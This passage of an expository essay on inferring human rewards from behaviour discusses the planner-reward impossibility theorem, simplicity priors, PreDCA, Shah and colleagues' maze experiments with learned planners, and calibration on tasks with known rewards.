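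Here $b$ is the map of biases, $\pi^*$ is the shortest program for the policy, and $K(b \mid \pi^*)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $b$ from $\pi^*$. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is right, this length is close to zero, because $\pi^*$ already contains the goals and the planner. Armstrong expects it to be large because nobody has found a simple way to derive biases from behaviour. That seems weak evidence, since nobody has had $\pi^*$ to work from, and no general procedure can find shortest programs.

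Kokotajlo doubted his own hypothesis for a different reason. The shortest program for a person might have many components and no natural division into a planner and a reward. People would then have to argue about which components an assistant should serve and which it should correct. Another participant in the debate said it would be astonishing if people had a reward in their heads that they were trying to maximise. If that is right, the shortest program could predict a person perfectly without specifying what an assistant should aim for.

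The result about negatives is harder to escape. Kokotajlo objected that one can double-negate a theory in any field, so if this defeated simplicity here, it would defeat it everywhere. But in physics the choice rarely matters. As *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains, two theories that make identical predictions keep the same relative odds whatever the data, and a physicist can use either. An assistant ordering Carol's lunch needs the right one. Kokotajlo's counterexample was that physicists also ask what would have happened under other conditions, and a law that merely lists events gives useless answers. However, physicists can often test those conditions, while Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the person would do under all of them, so it has no further tests to run.

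### What would a gap of one bit do, or twenty?

Behaviour cannot change the odds between pairs that fit it equally well, so those odds depend only on the prior. Suppose the impatience account of Carol (cake 6, salad 10) and its negative are the only two candidates. If one is $k$ bits shorter, the odds in its favour are $2^k$ to 1.

If the true account is one bit shorter, the assistant gives it a probability of 2/3. The expected value of salad is $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 10 - \tfrac{1}{3}\times 10 \approx 3.3$ and that of cake is 2, so the assistant serves salad. If the negative account is one bit shorter instead, both values become negative and the assistant cancels lunch. Changing the programming language could easily produce a one-bit difference. A programmer can store Carol's tastes as benefits and have the program look for the highest, or store them as costs and have it look for the lowest.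 The two programs are about equally long, and nothing in the code marks the numbers as good or bad for her.

A gap of 20 bits gives odds of 1,048,576 to 1. An assistant with those odds would be practically certain, even though 20 bits is trivial next to the complexity of a human being. So two pairs that the theorem puts within a small constant of each other may still have very different probabilities. The proofs don't establish whether those few bits would favour the right account, and in a different language they might favour the other one.

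The number of rivals matters too. A 20-bit lead over one rival is decisive, but a million rivals, each 20 bits longer than the intended pair, together have about as much probability as it does. In his exchange with Kokotajlo, Armstrong said two extra bits of information would be enough to rule out the degenerate pairs. Others almost as degenerate would then take their place, and excluding them all would more or less amount to specifying the intended pair by hand.

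### Scoring goals by how competent they make a person look

A later proposal keeps the preference for simple goals but adds a test of competence. *PreDCA: Vanessa Kosoy's Alignment Protocol* summarises a scheme by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy in which an AI system infers the goal $U$ of a person with policy $\pi^*$ (here simply the policy the person follows) by

$$P(U) \propto \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi}\left[\,U(\pi) \ge U(\pi^*)\,\right]}.$$

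The denominator is the probability that a randomly drawn policy would serve the goal at least as well as the person does. A goal scores highly if it is simple and the person is unusually good at achieving it.

Suppose a person's behaviour takes 60 bits to describe, and the random policies come from a simplicity prior. If a goal takes 30 bits to describe and only one random policy in $2^{50}$ would serve it as well as the person does, it scores $2^{20}$. The zero goal scores about 1, because every policy serves it equally well. "Do exactly what this person does" also scores about 1, because it takes about 60 bits to state and a random policy matches it about once in $2^{60}$ draws. The negative of the 30-bit goal scores about $2^{-30}$, because nearly any policy would serve it better than the person does. So the scheme rules out all the pairs that simplicity alone could not, provided the random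 policies come from a simplicity prior. A reader of *PreDCA* noticed that if every sequence of actions is equally likely instead, the goal of acting exactly like this particular brain wins once the person has taken more actions than the number of bits needed to describe the brain.

The scheme is most reliable for people who already get most of what they want, and it can fail for Carol. If all four possible policies for her two lunches are equally likely, three of them do at least as well as she does by her true reward, so the denominator is 3/4. If her tastes instead differ by situation, she makes the best choice both times and the denominator is 1/4. The system therefore chooses the second account and commits reverse absorption, unless that account's goal takes at least 1.6 more bits to describe than her true reward. The negative of her true reward also has a denominator of 3/4, because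 her lunches fall exactly halfway between the best and the worst.

A preference for simplicity may also favour cruder goals. Another reader compared happiness as measured by certain brain chemicals with happiness as people would understand it on reflection. The first is probably simpler to define, and an average person's behaviour promotes both about equally, so a preference for simplicity would select the first. Kosoy (2023) had conjectured that an ideal agent's behaviour would determine its goal almost uniquely, but conceded in the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023* that this was false as stated. One can change the goal only for what happens after an action the agent never takes, and the agent's behaviour stays optimal. Kosoy thought that a modified version of the conjecture might still hold.

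In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) developed a related measure that programs can compute. It quantifies how far a system pursues a given utility function, or any member of a class of utility functions that somebody still has to supply.

### The assumptions people share

People often agree about one another's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann inferred from this that people share normative assumptions, and they hold that a shared preference for simplicity would not be enough to explain the agreement. One such assumption is that people seldom want to be miserable, and another might be that somebody who regrets a choice probably made a mistake.

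The inference depends partly on the disputed conjecture. If the intended pair were the simplest, a shared preference for simple explanations could be enough to explain why people agree. Even then, something would have to decide between each account and its negative, which are almost equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann can consistently use disagreement about rationality as evidence for the conjecture and agreement as evidence for shared assumptions. Americans and Indians, for example, can explain a neighbour's conduct differently and still agree that the neighbour does not want to be ill.

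Agreement doesn't make the assumptions correct, and they are hard to write down. Armstrong compares them to social skills, which feel effortless to people but are very hard to program. He has also suggested that if an AI system already understood human concepts, it might be enough to tell it to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. That instruction would be short, but it would still be a normative assumption, because somebody has to choose the collection.

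### What this means for weight decay

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so engineers use substitutes. A common one is *weight decay*, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squares of a neural network's weights. A network with small weights need not have a short description, so the theorem does not show whether training with weight decay will end in a degenerate pair.

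Suppose a model has to explain why Carol takes cake at the counter 73% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 1. It writes this as $v + b$, where $v$ is how much more she values cake than salad and $b$ is a bias towards cake. Weight decay chooses the values that minimise $\lambda_v v^2 + \lambda_b b^2$ among those with $v + b = 1$, which gives

$$v = \frac{\lambda_b}{\lambda_v + \lambda_b}.$$

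With equal penalty weights, half of her choice counts as preference and half as bias. If the engineer penalises bias nine times as heavily, the preference rises to 0.9. The answer is now unique, but the split depends on the weights, and $v$ is positive whatever they are. In the impatience account, $v = 6 - 10 = -4$ and $b = 5$. With both weights set to 1, the total penalty for that account is 41, compared with 0.5 for the even split, so fitting the model to this one choice would never produce it.

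Weight decay cannot distinguish a reward from its negative in a typical design, where one network outputs the reward and a second takes it as input. Flipping the sign of the weights in the first network's last layer, and of the weights the second network applies to the reward, does not change the behaviour. It also leaves every squared weight the same, so the weight decay penalty does not change.

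A preference for simplicity in machine learning can reasonably be defended without assuming that the truth is simple. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) quotes one such defence, which treats Occam's razor as a means to an end within statistical learning theory, but finds no evident reason to think that simplicity helps with policy choices and other decisions. That doubt is well founded for planner-reward pairs, because learning theory is concerned with prediction errors and these pairs all predict the same behaviour.

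In practice, the outcome also depends on where training starts. If a planner starts close to Boltzmann rationality and changes only as much as it needs to fit the data, its starting point builds in the normative assumption that people mostly choose what is good for them. Armstrong and Mindermann called an early experiment of this kind a promising first try.

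## What happened when a neural network learned the planner and the rewards together?

Shah and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people in mazes. They wrote the reward functions for these people, so they could compare the inferred rewards with the true ones, which nobody can do for a real person. They knew of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem and did not expect to learn a planner without any assumptions, but they wanted to find out whether a few weak assumptions would be enough.

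### Twelve simulated people

Each maze was a random grid of 14 by 14 squares, at least half of them open. Seven squares carried a positive or negative reward. At each step the person moved in one of four directions or stayed put, and they could keep collecting a reward by staying on its square. Moves sometimes failed and sent the person sideways, so walking beside a group of negative rewards was risky.

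One of the simulated people planned perfectly and five had a bias. Two of the five were hyperbolic discounters. The *naive* one did not foresee temptation and stopped at a small reward on the way to a large one. The *sophisticated* one took a longer and more dangerous route to avoid passing the small reward. A *myopic* person looked only a few steps ahead and might never notice the best square. An *overconfident* person overestimated the chance that a move would succeed and walked close to penalties, while an *underconfident* one made long detours around them. Each of the six also had a noisy version that valued actions in the same way but chose among them by the softmax formula.

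The learning program had 8,000 demonstrations for each of these twelve people. Each demonstration was a complete policy for one maze that gave the person's move on every square. Shah and colleagues ran each experiment with ten random seeds and averaged the results.

### A planner that training can adjust

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes their weights in small steps that reduce their error. To learn a planner this way, Shah and colleagues needed a network that could plan, so they used a value iteration network, which *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) had introduced for finding routes. The network imitates value iteration, a standard algorithm that, in a maze, repeatedly sets each square's value to the reward there plus the discounted value of the best next square. Each update involves only neighbouring squares, so one pass through the kind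 of layer used in image recognition can carry it out. The layer's weights serve as the transition probabilities, and slightly wrong weights can represent a bias such as overconfidence.

Before it plans, the network converts the reward map it receives into an internal one, and training also adjusts this conversion. Tamar and colleagues point out that the internal rewards need not be the true ones. That did not matter for their purpose, because a map with the wrong numbers can still lead to the right route. When the aim is to infer rewards, however, it means the planner can absorb the person's goals, because the conversion can undo a change to the rewards, such as a reversal of every sign. Shah and colleagues applied a small weight-decay penalty to the planner, which does not rule out such a reversal, and they did not penalise the rewards.

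### Two ways to get round the theorem

Write $f_\theta$ for the planner network with weights $\theta$, $W$ for a list of mazes, $R$ for their reward functions and $\Pi$ for the person's policies. A loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the predicted action probabilities match the observed ones. There are three ways to reduce it:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{train the planner, with } R \text{ fixed:} \quad & \min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(W,R),\,\Pi\big)\\
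\text{train the rewards, with } \theta \text{ fixed:} \quad & \min_{R}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(W,R),\,\Pi\big)\\
\text{train both jointly:} \quad & \min_{\theta,\,R}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(W,R),\,\Pi\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

*Algorithm 1* uses the first two operations in turn and assumes somebody knows the person's rewards in some of the mazes. It trains the planner on 7,000 mazes with known rewards, then freezes it. For the remaining 1,000 mazes, it adjusts the rewards until the frozen planner reproduces what the person does.

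*Algorithm 2* does not use known rewards and instead assumes that the person is near-optimal. It first simulates a perfect planner in 7,000 mazes and trains the network to imitate it. It then holds this planner fixed while it makes a first guess at the real person's rewards. Finally, it trains the planner and the rewards jointly on all 8,000 demonstrations. This step can change the planner to fit the person's biases, but the planner starts out as a model of someone with no biases.

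Starting at an optimal planner only loosely expresses the belief that people are nearly optimal, a point the podcast host Filan (2020) put to Shah in an interview about the experiment. When only the starting point expresses this belief, the strength of the assumption depends on incidental choices such as the step size and the length of training. Filan suggested penalising the network for moving away from the optimal weights. Shah replied that initialisation was the first approach he thought of, and agreed that a penalty would probably be easier to control.

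Both algorithms also assume that a person plans the same way in every maze, so a single network has to model the person's planning in all of them.

### How much of the true reward each method recovered

Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward function by giving it to a perfect planner and measuring how much *true* reward the resulting behaviour earned, as a percentage of the maximum. The score does not involve the learned planner. Positive and negative rewards roughly balanced in these mazes, so a random reward function would earn about zero. The score is lenient in that, as Shah told Filan, it depends mostly on finding the square with the highest reward, so a score of 86% does not mean that 86% of the reward map is right.

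For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate either a perfect planner or a Boltzmann-rational one, the two standard assumptions in IRL, then froze it and used it to infer rewards. They also ran Algorithm 2 without its first steps, so the planner did not start out optimal, and tried alternating between training the planner and the rewards instead of training them jointly. The last row of the table shows results from an exact calculation instead of the network. The accuracy column shows how often each planner-reward pair predicted the perfect planner's actions in new mazes.

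| Method | True reward, average of all 12 people (%) | True reward, perfect planner only (%) | Accuracy in new mazes, perfect planner only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 | 61.3 |
| Assume Boltzmann | 79.7 | 73.9 | 59.8 |
| Algorithm 1 (known rewards) | 89.5 | 86.9 | 62.0 |
| Algorithm 2 (optimal start, joint) | 86.4 | 88.5 | 63.6 |
| Optimal start, alternating | 85.0 | 86.2 | 62.8 |
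| No optimal start, joint | 2.6 | 2.6 | 72.4 |
| No optimal start, alternating | −3.9 | −4.2 | 63.0 |
| Exact planner, assumed | 71.9 | 98.1 | 25.7 |

On average, both algorithms did better than either standard assumption. Without the optimal start, the inferred rewards were almost worthless, so sharing a single planner across 8,000 mazes was not enough to prevent the failure.

### Did the network learn biases or noise?

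The averages hide a large difference between noisy and noise-free people. Averaging the scores for each group of six separately gives the following.

| Method | Noise-free people (%) | Noisy people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal | 87 | 47 |
| Assume Boltzmann | 75 | 85 |
| Algorithm 1 | 87 | 92 |
| Algorithm 2 | 87 | 86 |
| Exact planner, assumed | 96 | 48 |

For people who acted without noise, learning the planner brought almost no gain over assuming that they were optimal, even though five of the six were biased. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because a program that assumes optimality can identify the best square as long as a biased person still ends up there, and the score depends mostly on identifying that square.

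Most of Algorithm 2's advantage came from handling noise. Assuming optimality worked badly for several of the noisy people, scoring only 8.5% for the noisy version of the perfect planner. Algorithm 2 scored 91.3% for that person, but the Boltzmann assumption scored 90.7%. An observer who knew only whether each person was noisy, and picked the matching standard assumption, would have averaged about 86% over all twelve people, the same as Algorithm 2. Algorithm 2 did have to infer which kind of person it was watching, which is useful but much less than learning an unknown bias.

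Algorithm 1 showed the clearest sign of a learned bias with the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, scoring 98.5% for the naive one and 98.8% for the sophisticated one. The better standard assumption reached only 77.3% and 74.5%, and Algorithm 2 did about as well, with 75.8% and 77.0%. So the network could represent this bias when given the rewards, but joint training from an optimal start mostly failed to learn it.

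These two people also account for all of Algorithm 1's lead over Algorithm 2. Over the other ten, Algorithm 2 was slightly ahead, by 88.4% to 87.7%, without knowing any of the rewards. Shah told Filan that this surprised him, because known rewards provide a real learning signal and the impossibility result doesn't apply when they are available. The paper's explanation is that most of the simulated people were close to optimal, which Algorithm 2 starts by assuming and Algorithm 1 has to learn from the data.

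In the same interview, Shah had come to view Boltzmann rationality more favourably. He thought a model of a person mainly needs to give every action a reasonable probability and rank better actions above worse ones. The results fit this view fairly well. The Boltzmann assumption was never the best choice for a noise-free person, but its lowest score for any person was 70.7%, compared with 7.0% for the optimality assumption.

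### The best predictions came with worthless rewards

Shah and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted behaviour. They kept the rewards where they were, moved the walls, and used the learned planner and the inferred rewards together to predict what the person would do. Several actions are often equally good in a maze, so even a sound model cannot get close to 100% accuracy. Guessing at random among the five actions would give 20%.

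Joint training without the optimal start predicted actions most accurately for all twelve people. For the perfect planner, it got 72.4% of actions right, compared with 63.6% for Algorithm 2, but its inferred rewards achieved only 2.6% of what was attainable, compared with 88.5% for Algorithm 2. The exact planner's inferred rewards achieved 98.1%, but it got only 25.7% of actions right, which is not much better than guessing. An engineer who chose among the eight methods by their accuracy in new mazes would pick one whose rewards are useless and rank the one with the best rewards last.

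The two alternating versions make a cleaner comparison because they differ only in their starting point and predict the perfect planner equally well. Accuracy was 62.8% with the optimal start and 63.0% without it, but the inferred rewards earned 86.2% with the optimal start and −4.2% without it. Prediction accuracy therefore gave no indication of the 90-percentage-point difference in the value of the inferred goals.

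This result is a measured example of absorption. A person's path through a maze depends on where the rewards are, and the learned planner and rewards together predict that path, but the learned rewards are useless to a perfect planner. So whatever the pair has learned about the person's goals is either in the planner or in a form that only this planner can use.

For example, suppose a person walks down a corridor to square 7 because the reward is there. A program could learn that the reward is at square 6, along with a planner that always goes one square past the highest reward, as if the person had a bias toward overshooting. Together, the learned reward and planner correctly predict that the person will stop at square 7. But a robot that corrects for the supposed bias will stop at square 6 and get the person no reward.

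Moving the walls does not expose the mistake. Let $g$ be any reversible change to a reward map, such as shifting every reward by one square or reversing every sign. Define a new planner that undoes the change before it plans:

$$f'(w, r) = f\big(w,\, g^{-1}(r)\big), \qquad \text{so that} \qquad f'\big(w,\, g(r)\big) = f(w, r) \ \text{ for every maze } w.$$

The altered planner and altered rewards together make the same predictions as the original pair in every maze, including mazes not used in training. Testing on new data is the standard way to catch a model that has memorised its training examples, but it misses this error because it tests the planner and reward together. The altered pair has learned a rule that holds in every maze and divides it wrongly between the two. Scoring the reward on its own does reveal the error, but this requires the true reward, which is available only in a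 simulation.

Shah described the learned rewards to Filan as basically arbitrary, which fits the reported results better than a reversal of every sign, the change $g$ that had seemed most dangerous in theory. If every run had reversed the signs of the true rewards, the perfect planner would have headed for the worst squares and scored far below zero. If half the runs had reversed them and half had learned the true rewards, scores would have swung between roughly −90% and 90%, and the average of ten runs would have been uncertain by about 30 points, rather than the reported 3.7.

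Oddly, joint training without the optimal start scores 2.6%, with the same uncertainty of 3.7 points, for every one of the twelve people. The rewards may have hardly moved from their starting values, leaving them the same whichever person the program was watching, while the planner learned to predict without them. The result would then be close to the indifferent pair, in which the planner accounts for all the behaviour. An error in compiling the table could also have produced the repetition, which Shah and colleagues do not comment on. The alternating version's scores vary from person to person and all lie between −8.7% and −0.8%, so the finding of failure does not depend on the repeated score.

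Starting from an optimal planner may have prevented these failures because gradient descent moves in small steps that each improve the fit, and it tends to stop at the first good solution it reaches. Planners that ignore rewards and predict badly lie between a planner that seeks rewards and one that avoids them, so training is unlikely to get from one to the other. The theorem still allows training to turn an optimal planner into a degenerate one. This is a plausible explanation of why the method worked in these mazes, but it doesn't guarantee success with other networks or with people whose behavior is further from optimal.

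### The cost of an approximate planner

Shah and colleagues called their findings "mixed" because the benefit of learning the planner was "dwarfed" by the loss from planning with a neural network. They measured this loss by comparing the network with an exact planner, which has no weights to learn. The exact planner performs value iteration with a smooth formula in place of the maximum, so that gradients can pass through it to the rewards. When the person planned perfectly, the exact planner recovered 98.1% of the attainable reward, while a network trained to imitate a perfect planner recovered 87.3%. The assumption of perfect planning was correct in both cases, so the gap of about 11 points comes from approximation alone.

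The paper's text compares the 98.1% with 86.9% for Algorithm 1 and 86.2% for Algorithm 2, but the 86.2% seems to be a mix-up. The paper defines Algorithm 2 as joint training, and its results table lists 88.5% for joint training and 86.2% for the version that alternates. Using 88.5% narrows the gap between Algorithm 2 and the 98.1% from 11.9 points to 9.6, which doesn't change the conclusion.

Whether "dwarfed" is fair depends on who is being watched. It is fair for noise-free people, for whom the exact planner averaged 96% despite ignoring every bias, while the learned planners averaged 87%. For noisy people, the exact planner averaged only 48%. It fell to 8.7% for the noisy versions of the perfect planner and the overconfident person, where Algorithm 2 scored 91.3% and 86.3%. The network trained on optimal behaviour also collapsed for these two people, which suggests a common cause. A model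 that allows for almost no mistakes has to attribute each one to a reward that isn't there. An exact planner that allowed for the right amount of noise might have done much better, but Shah and colleagues did not test one.

Some of the loss came from the size of the network. Each pass carries information about a reward only about one square further, so Tamar and colleagues had chosen the number of passes in proportion to the size of the maze. Ten passes are few for a maze of 14 by 14 squares with walls in the way. Shah told Filan that the network was probably too shallow to plan optimally. At one stage it learned so badly that Shah tried to work out by hand which weights would produce optimal plans. He found that none would until he added another layer to the part that handles rewards.

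Planning networks have improved a great deal since then. In *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the original design never reached goals more than 30 steps away in 15-by-15 mazes. One fault was that it used the same transition weights everywhere, whether the next square was open or a wall. Their version computes these weights from the map and can be up to 5,000 layers deep. It reached the goal nearly every time in mazes up to 35 by 35, and 89% of the time on routes of 1,200 to 1,800 steps in 100-by-100 mazes.

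A network like this could remove much of the approximation error that Shah and colleagues blamed for their results, but it would not remove absorption. A more capable planner has more capacity to encode information that belongs in the reward, and the exact planner avoided absorption only because it had nothing to adjust. Wang and colleagues also trained their network to find shortest paths to known goals, using the length of each shortest path, which an observer who does not know the goal cannot supply.

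### What the experiment leaves open

All twelve people were programs, and their biases were variations on the same algorithm that the network imitates. This probably made the biases easier to learn than real ones. Filan objected that many human biases are mistakes about how the world works, not mistakes in planning. Shah answered that a planner can in principle include false beliefs, but that he had picked this kind of bias because he had some idea of how to deal with it. No real person will provide complete policies for 8,000 tasks, and few people keep exactly the same bias from one kind of task to another. The rewards depended only on the square, not the action, so the program could not explain a habit such as turning left as something the person enjoyed. With real people, reverse absorption could happen in this way.

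Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) reran the main part of the experiment in *Supervised Reward Inference*. They used 30 seeds and as much of the original code as they could, and compared Algorithm 1 and the standard assumptions with a method that learns to map behaviour directly to rewards. Their description of the rerun does not include joint training without an optimal start, so the evidence that accurate predictions can come with worthless rewards is still limited to ten seeds in one kind of maze. The formula for altered pairs shows that the same thing can happen in any domain where the planner is flexible enough to undo a change to the rewards, but experiments would have to measure how often training produces this result.

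## Does it help to calibrate on tasks whose rewards are known?

An observer who cannot separate Carol's impatience from her tastes at the canteen could watch her in a different task, where there is little doubt about what she wants. Suppose a researcher offers her tokens, each worth one unit to her at the moment she receives it. She takes 6 tokens now over 10 tomorrow, but she takes 10 tomorrow over 4 now. If she multiplies the value of anything delayed by a factor $d$, these choices imply

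$$10d < 6 \quad\text{and}\quad 10d > 4, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 0.4 < d < 0.6.$$

The researcher can now go back to the lunches. Let $c$ be the value of cake and $s$ the value of salad. When Carol orders ahead she has to wait for both, so choosing salad means that $ds > dc$, and therefore $s > c$. At the counter she prefers cake now to the benefit of salad tomorrow, so $c > ds$. Since $d$ is above 0.4, salad is worth less than 2.5 times as much as cake:

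$$c < s < 2.5\,c.$$

Her true values of 6 and 10 fall inside this range. An assistant that relies on it serves salad on both occasions, and she loses nothing. The assistant could not yet determine whether two cakes would be better for her than one salad, but further offers could narrow $d$ to 0.5, which would put $s$ below $2c$ and show that the two cakes are better.

In *known-reward calibration*, a researcher fits the planner on tasks where they assume they know the person's reward, then uses the fitted planner on tasks where the reward is unknown. Algorithm 1 in the maze experiment worked this way, and on average it beat both standard assumptions.

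### Why known rewards break the tie

The rival accounts of Carol's lunches all fit her behavior because an error in the planner can offset an error in the reward. Once the researcher fixes the reward, it can no longer offset the planner's error. Carol takes 6 tokens now over 10 tomorrow, but she waits for the 10 when the alternative is 4 now. An unbiased planner would wait for the 10 tokens instead of taking 6. The negated planner picks the option with the lowest discounted value, and 10 tokens tomorrow are worth 5 now, so it would make the opposite choice from Carol both times. A planner that ignored rewards would choose the same way between tokens now and tokens tomorrow whatever the amounts, but Carol's choice changes with the amount.

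All of this concerns how she plans for tokens. In Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, a planner can be any rule that assigns a policy to each reward function, so it can treat each reward function differently. Such a planner could halve the value of delayed tokens and still ignore what she wants for lunch. The token offers fill in two entries of an infinite table, and the researcher fills in the rest by assuming that $d$ is the same for tokens and food. Calibration therefore still requires the assumptions that the researcher knows what the person wants in the calibration task and that the person plans the same way elsewhere.

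There is also a smaller gap. The token task shows that Carol is impatient, but to conclude that impatience explains why she chooses cake, the researcher still has to assume that her tastes are the same at the counter as on the order sheet. She would make all the same choices if she were impatient but also valued cake at 6 and salad at 5 whenever she stood at the counter.

### Coin flips and tennis serves

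Economists proposed this kind of calibration before machine-learning researchers did, using money instead of tokens. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, describe a woman who has just seen a fair coin land heads three times. She prefers a bet that pays \$85 on heads and \$120 on tails to one that pays \$120 on heads and \$90 on tails. Her choice is worth \$102.50 on average, and the other bet is worth \$105. If she wants money and values every dollar equally, she must think the probability of tails is above 35/65, or about 54%. After three tails she makes the mirror-image choice, and when she has seen no flips she takes the better bet. She evidently believes in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that tails becomes more likely after a run of heads.

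The researcher can then learn which fruit she prefers. After three heads, she would rather have 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails than 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. She gives up a piece of fruit to put the oranges on the side she thinks is coming, so she must like oranges more than apples. A researcher who explained her money bets as a taste for betting on changes could not tell from this choice which fruit she prefers.

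If we know her mistake, we can also help her. Suppose she can bet on the coin that has landed heads three times, or on a new coin where one of the two payments in each bet is a dollar lower. On the new coin she would pick the bet worth more, which averages \$104.50, so she gains \$2 on average by taking the offer that looks worse. Left to herself, she might choose the old coin because it pays more and because she thinks she can predict it.

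Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, turn the example into a general method and drop the assumption that she values every dollar equally. The prize is always \$1, and only the chance of winning varies. The researcher draws a number $r$ between 0 and 1. A bet on tails wins with probability $1-r$ if tails comes up, and a bet on heads wins with probability $r$ if heads comes up. Someone who gives tails a probability $p$ should bet on tails when

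$$p(1-r) > (1-p)\,r, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > r.$$

The value of $r$ at which she switches sides is therefore her estimate of $p$. If it is 0.55 after six heads and 0.45 after six tails, either she is wrong about the coin or she likes betting that it will change sides, even when doing so loses money. The data cannot rule out that preference. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge this and state a result closely related to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, that any behaviour, combined with any claim about what makes a person better off, is consistent with perfect rationality if we may attribute any preferences to the person. They prefer to explain her choices as a mistake because that is psychologically plausible and also explains choices in other settings.

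In professional tennis, winning can be treated as the known reward. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, studied whether servers aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. If both players play optimally against each other, every serve strategy should give the server the same chance of winning the game, since otherwise the server would switch to a better one. The data contradicted this prediction. The researchers computed each server's best strategy, and for most elite players it won significantly more often than the mix of serves they used. If servers want only to win, the shortfall must come from their planning, for example from false beliefs about which serves work.

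*The efficiency of top agents* (2009), a study of serving at Wimbledon, treats that assumption about motives as reasonable because the players are highly trained and compete for large prizes. It is among the safest assumptions about what people want, but a player who enjoys hitting an unreturnable serve might still accept a slightly lower chance of winning, and the calculation would count that enjoyment as an error.

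### Fitting false beliefs and unreliable choices

In machine learning, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, used known rewards to learn people's false beliefs about how the world responds to them. Someone who steers badly on ice may be steering well for the road they think they are on. The program looks for the transition function $\hat T$ that makes the observed actions most probable:

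$$\max_{\hat T}\ \sum_i \sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi_{\hat T,\,R_i}(a \mid s).$$

Here $R_i$ is the known reward in task $i$, and $\pi_{\hat T, R_i}$ is the softmax policy of someone who wants $R_i$ and believes $\hat T$.

One task with a known reward is not enough to identify a player's beliefs. The absurd belief that every button leads straight to the target would explain any sequence of button presses. It stops fitting when the target moves, because every button would then have to lead to two different places. In simulated grids with 49 possible targets, the learned beliefs became more accurate as the number of training tasks grew.

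Reddy and colleagues then simulated a person who had mixed up the controls, and tried to infer this person's rewards in new tasks. A standard method failed when it assumed the person's beliefs were correct, but recovered accurate rewards when it used the beliefs learned from tasks with known rewards. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than the calibrated method, as the impossibility theorem would lead one to expect.

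They also tested twelve real people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags, and took the game's own scoring as the known reward. The players' actions best fit a game running more slowly than the real one. An assistant then replaced each action with the one whose real effect came closest to what the player apparently expected. Players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their agreement that their intended actions had been carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

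This is good evidence that calibrating on a known reward can produce useful help for real people, but weaker evidence that the program had found what the players believed. The players may have known the speed but been unable to react in time, which would also make their play look suited to a slower game. The assistant helps in either case. The landing site varied between nine positions, but the assistant only had to work out where the player wanted the craft to go next. The study with real people therefore did not test whether a calibrated planner can uncover an unknown reward function.

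Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, calibrated only $\beta$, a single number in the softmax formula. Researchers cannot separate $\beta$ from the scale of the rewards by passively observing behaviour. But if they know that one option is better by exactly one unit, they can calculate $\beta$ from how often the person picks it.

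Overestimating a person's reliability does more damage than underestimating it. Suppose a person chooses an option whose true reward is $\Delta$ lower than that of the best option. If the program assumes reliability $\hat\beta$, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most $e^{-\hat\beta\Delta}$. For $\Delta = 2$, this limit is 14% with $\hat\beta = 1$ but only 0.25% with $\hat\beta = 3$, so a program that overestimates the person's reliability can reject the right goal after one mistake.

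In simulated grids, four known rewards with five answers each were enough to estimate $\beta$ well, and the fitted value worked about as well as the true one for people who followed the softmax formula. Among people with systematic biases, fitting $\beta$ improved results for those who were short-sighted or attended mostly to the most intense moments, but not for optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. An optimist's best-fitting $\beta$ varied with the reward function even though the bias stayed the same, so a value measured on some goals was wrong for others.

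Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who gave demonstrations with deliberately slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. The researchers calibrated on four rewards and inferred the fifth. Calibration helped with the demonstrations but mattered less for the comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly. The researchers gave participants the goals to follow. They note that this assumes one can "incept" a reward into a person's head, and they leave open how to estimate $\beta$ when one cannot.

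### Going straight from behaviour to rewards

The methods so far first learn how rewards produce behaviour and then search for a reward that would produce what they observe. Schwarzer and colleagues skip the planner. In their method, supervised reward inference, a neural network takes recorded behaviour as input and predicts the reward directly. It learns from examples in which the researchers have both the behaviour $B$ and the reward $R$, by minimising the average squared error

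$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat R_\theta(s, B) - R(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

over states $s$. One part of the network condenses a set of recordings into a list of numbers that represents the task. Another part takes those numbers and any state, and predicts the reward there. The labelled states need not be ones the person visited, which is useful because an assistant may later go to places where the person never went.

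A network trained to minimise squared error learns an average. Given enough data, its prediction approaches $\mathbb{E}[R(s) \mid B]$, the average reward in state $s$ among all the people in the training data who behave like this one. An average is all that an assistant needs if it wants to do as well as possible in expectation. The total reward from a policy is a sum of the rewards in the states it visits, so the expected total over all the possible rewards equals the total under their average $\bar R$:

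$$\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^{\pi}\big] = V_{\bar R}^{\pi}.$$

The policy that is best for $\bar R$ therefore also has the highest expected value. This is the core of Schwarzer and colleagues' theorem that the method approaches the best result achievable from the behaviour provided.

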